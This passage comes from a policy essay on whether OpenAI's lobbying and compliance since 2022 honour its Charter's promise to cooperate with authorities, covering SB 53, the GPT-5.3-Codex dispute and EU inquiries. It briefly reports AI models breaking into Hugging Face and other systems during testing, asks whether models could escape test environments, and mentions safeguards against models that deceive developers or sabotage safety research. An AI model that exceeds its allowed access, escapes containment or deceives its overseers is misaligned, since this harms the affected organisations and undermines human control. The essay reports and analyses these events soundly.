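OpenAI probably already does most of what it proposed, so its support commits it to less. The support still matters, because a legal duty is harder to abandon in a bad quarter than a voluntary practice, and it would also bind OpenAI's rivals. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI supported only rules it already met and fought every rule that would change its behaviour. Its support for the notice rule is evidence against that, since the rule would have made OpenAI answer for a failure it had just had. Support for a government veto would be a better test, but OpenAI excluded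 one from its blueprint.

The complaint that OpenAI is drafting the rules itself is harder to answer. In July Lehane told states which elements belong in a safety law and treated additions as a danger. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. Silence about one proposal isn't opposition to it, and companies routinely try to influence the laws that govern them. Under the binding-rules reading of the pledge, OpenAI may draft the rules as long as they are enforceable. The risk is that legislators will treat the company's draft as the most that anyone could reasonably ask for. The three December bills suggest that this has not happened in Congress.

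### Does late support make up for earlier opposition?

The cooperation clause is a continuing promise, so it makes sense to judge each period separately. If OpenAI broke it by opposing SB 1047 in 2024, supporting SB 315 in 2026 may have kept the promise that year but did not undo the earlier breach. California had no comparable law for the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an outcome OpenAI had argued for.

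Later support can still repair some of the damage, depending on how closely the new rules resemble SB 1047. OpenAI now supports most of that bill's provisions, including annual audits, though the blueprint has no equivalent of its shutdown requirement. The company has also dropped its objection to states legislating on the subject.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four California bills in the past but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This is believable, because Astra was much more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2024, and models had begun breaking into other companies' systems. Legislators should also want companies to revise their positions when the evidence changes, and a company that gets no credit for doing so has less reason to do it again.

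The explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's opposition in 2024 and 2025. Altman had asked for licences in 2023, when the company's models were far weaker. The case for binding rules was always that they should be ready before the dangerous systems were. Because laws take time to work, a developer that waits for alarming capabilities before supporting one will usually do so too late. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

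OpenAI could also change its mind again, as Altman's principle of adaptability allows, and its statements in favour of regulation don't prevent that. SB 315 is the most durable result of its support in 2026, because even then the company must undergo the Illinois audits unless it persuades the state's legislature to repeal them or Congress to override them.

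## If the clause promised deference to regulators, what lobbying would it allow?

If OpenAI promised to defer to public authorities, how much it may lobby depends on how much deference it promised. Under a strong promise, OpenAI could not try to influence an authority's decisions at all, and most of its political activity since 2022 would be a violation, including some that its critics liked. A weaker promise would allow nearly all of its open lobbying but require it to accept the authority's decisions once they are made.

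### Why OpenAI might owe deference

The best argument for deference starts from the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Suppose a trustee looks after a house for two children and wants to buy it herself. Even if she is honest and offers a fair price, she generally can't legally approve the sale herself, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she stands to gain. She has to disclose her interest and get approval from someone independent, such as a court.

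OpenAI has the same conflict of interest when a legislature considers a safety law. A rule that delayed a new model by three months might protect the public and cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. OpenAI's managers might think the delay unnecessary, and they might be right, but they would find it hard to know whether the money had influenced them. Legislators have their own interests, such as re-election, but they don't normally share in OpenAI's profits, and voters can remove them.

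Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. The open letter Not For Private Gain argued that the founders chose a nonprofit, with an enforceable duty to favour the public over investors, because they thought a profit-seeking developer of AGI would harm the public. Since October 2025, OpenAI's directors have been free to weigh shareholders' interests on most matters. That worsens the conflict of interest, which strengthens the case for letting someone else decide.

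However, the comparison with a trustee supports the weak form better than the strong one. A trustee who asks a court to approve a sale must tell the court what she knows and abide by its ruling, but she may also explain why she thinks the sale would be good for the children. If OpenAI sincerely thinks a law would hurt people, its duty to humanity is a reason to say so.

It is also unclear which authority speaks for humanity. California's legislature represents about 39 million people, and a rule it makes for OpenAI may affect users in every country. This is more a reason to be modest about any one legislature's authority than to prefer OpenAI's judgement, because nobody elected the company.

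### Four objections to deference

The Charter's wording counts against the strong form, since OpenAI did not mention regulators in it and expected to do some advocacy. The weak form needs much less support from the text. If a club member argues against a rule, loses the vote and then ignores the rule, the other members can fairly say that he has stopped cooperating.

Authorities also disagree with each other, so OpenAI may have to resist one to defer to another. On 12 June 2026, as a coalition of states began investigating OpenAI, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for documents about advertising, children, health data and its models' tendency to flatter users. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that the White House and Congress were then negotiating a law that could override some state AI laws. Congress had not passed one, so the states kept their powers,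 and OpenAI said it intended to engage constructively with the states.

Many conflicts of this kind are about what the law should become, and a company can usually still work out what it has to do today. The conflict is harder when one authority demands what another forbids. Under the weak form, OpenAI should then tell both about the conflict and ask a court or legislature to settle it. The strong form has an advantage in political disputes, because a company that lobbies nobody doesn't have to take sides.

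The strong form is much harder to defend here, because legislators need the laboratories' technical knowledge. OpenAI describes its direct lobbying as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts", which officials do need. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has only about 40 people working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Letting a company answer questions and publish its test results without recommending a policy, as a defender of the strong form might suggest, would not fully solve this, because officials can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, and technical facts often imply a recommendation. If OpenAI knew that a bill's threshold would miss a dangerous type of model, telling the sponsor would be an attempt to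 change the bill.

Relying on companies for information has its own risks. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly supply information and labour to legislators who already agree with them. If that is true of OpenAI, the information it provides helps its allies more than it informs the legislature. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its technical evidence and offering the same briefings to a bill's supporters and opponents. Governments can also consult other experts, as the Commission does through its scientific panel of independent advisers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the panel warned the Commission in October 2026 that leading laboratories had inadequate security and safety practices.

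The strong form would also forbid OpenAI to lobby for stricter rules. Altman's request for licences in 2023, OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois and its call for national rules in September 2026 would all be breaches. There is a case for this ban, though it looks absurd. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Scholars call this regulatory capture. If Stigler was right, legislators should be suspicious when a company asks for regulation.

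Even if OpenAI's proposals deserve suspicion, it need not stay silent. When it openly asks for a rule, critics can look for the advantage it would gain. The philosopher Joseph Heath suggests a narrower limit on lobbying. He thinks companies should not oppose rules that correct market failures or try to create barriers that keep competitors out. By his standard, OpenAI could ask for audits of its own models, but not for licence terms designed to exclude start-ups. This would prevent much of the harm that worried Stigler while still allowing useful proposals.

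None of the four objections defeats the weak form, but it permits almost any open lobbying before a decision, including the letter against SB 1047. It also requires the company to accept decisions in good faith, which can go further than obeying the law for fear of punishment. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI earned that much about every ten minutes in December 2026, so it could easily treat the fine as a fee for breaking the law.

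A company that accepted the legislature's decision could still go to court or campaign openly to change the law. But it would follow the law even when breaking it was cheaper, answer regulators' questions fully, and not exploit unclear wording.

### The threat to leave Europe

In London on 24 May 2023, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

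A company that stops selling in a country because it can't meet the rules there has still obeyed them, and legislators should want to know if a draft law would have that effect. But a warning that the company might leave is also a threat, because legislators must then choose between the rule and a service that many of their voters use. Altman's quick retreat suggests that OpenAI had not concluded it would have to leave. If so, he put pressure on European legislators by describing a loss they were unlikely to face.

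This is the clearest case considered here of OpenAI resisting authorities, though the resistance was mild and brief. It would breach the strong form but not the weak form, because the EU had not yet adopted the law and Altman had said that OpenAI would try to comply.

OpenAI's later conduct in Europe looks like acceptance. OpenAI stayed, signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI and made its Irish company responsible for complying with the code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published by OpenAI, also supports a second EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content.

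### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law.

The dispute was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that the High level also required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

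OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

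Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). That is a good question about the July models, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February.

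The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no authority appears to have ruled publicly on the claim, so OpenAI does not seem to have defied a decision. But it released the model based on its own reading of a rule it had written and considered unclear. A more deferential company would have clarified the wording before the release, as the Midas Project said OpenAI should have done, or applied the extra safeguards until it had.

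Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, sees a wider problem in the lack of an independent body to settle such disputes before a model ships. Without one, the company's interpretation prevails by default. A promise to accept an authority's decision then does little unless the company also asks the authority to decide.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Three months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a Frontier Governance Framework, a different document for California and the EU to hold it to (OpenAI, 2026). The framework explained how OpenAI's practices matched the new legal requirements. OpenAI added that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and goes beyond what the law requires.

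OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53, and is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers of danger for most of these risks. OpenAI promises to review it at least once a year, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

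Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The main differences concern these points:

| Issue | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further until it has specified suitable safeguards | No automatic halt, but OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high |
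| Outside experts | Third parties evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging dangers and safeguards | Makes recommendations |

The differences matter because SB 53's penalties now apply to the weaker document. If OpenAI kept developing a model that had reached the highest level of danger, it would break its own policy, but probably not the framework it published for California. And if the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February, as the Midas Project assumed, OpenAI has since reduced what the state can enforce. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI made the change because of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had already published a thinner document of its own for SB 53, according to Gallagher.

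The critics inferred that OpenAI was no longer firmly committed to the promises it left out. They may be right, but many companies set themselves stricter rules than the law requires, and few want to be fined for missing a voluntary target. The Preparedness Framework also still had some effect. Not For Private Gain itself noted that OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level in cybersecurity.

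Under the weak form, the new framework shows acceptance of authority, though only the minimum. California's legislature chose to let developers write their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI used that freedom. This illustrates the limits of the weak form more than any defiance by OpenAI, because a company can accept a law that lets it set its own standards without setting them high.

### The question about a joint slowdown

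*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether AI companies could legally coordinate a slowdown in developing their most advanced models. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. If four laboratories agreed to delay their next models by six months, they might use the time to make the models safer, but their customers would keep paying for older models without any rival offering something better.

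The weak form recommends asking before acting, and a simple request for information might satisfy even the strong form. A request for an exemption is different because it is an attempt to change the law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competition.

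*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Stigler's theory explains this suspicion, since permission to limit competition is valuable to almost any industry. But the two requests are compatible, because a careful company can lose ground to a careless one. OpenAI could make its case more credible by asking only for a narrow antitrust exemption, with a public authority supervising any agreement.

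On 15 September, Altman said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). OpenAI didn't need permission to slow down alone. But if he meant that it would coordinate with its rivals before anyone had told it whether this was legal, he was disregarding the authority OpenAI had just consulted.

Within days, four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's refusal to wait and a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that coordination would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,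 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements may show only that several companies favoured the same policy, not that they made an agreement.

OpenAI's original question shows that it accepted regulators' authority, but what it did next is unresolved. The issue became more pressing on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI progress. If the government refuses an exemption, the weak form of deference lets OpenAI keep asking for one, but not carry out an unlawful agreement in the meantime.

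### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's inquiries are the most direct test because the Commission has legal power over OpenAI. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By mid-October the office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered subjects such as security, including whether the companies tested their models in environments the models could not escape.

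Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This counts slightly against OpenAI, since a company that had promised active cooperation should not need a formal demand. It would count more if the AI Office had said what was missing. A first set of documents may fall short because the company is hiding something or because the regulator has new questions.

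Whether the AI Act covers the break-ins is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in the Euronews report, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that stage. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny.

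OpenAI answered the requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion at its current revenue. Unlike California, it can therefore impose a penalty large enough to matter to a company of this size.

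OpenAI has accepted the Commission's authority so far, but it was required to answer the Commission's requests, so its replies are weak evidence of deference. If the Commission opens an investigation, OpenAI could argue in court that the Act doesn't cover testing and still satisfy the weak form of deference, provided it kept answering questions and complied with the final judgment. It would breach that form if it withheld records or ignored a binding order while it waited for a ruling.
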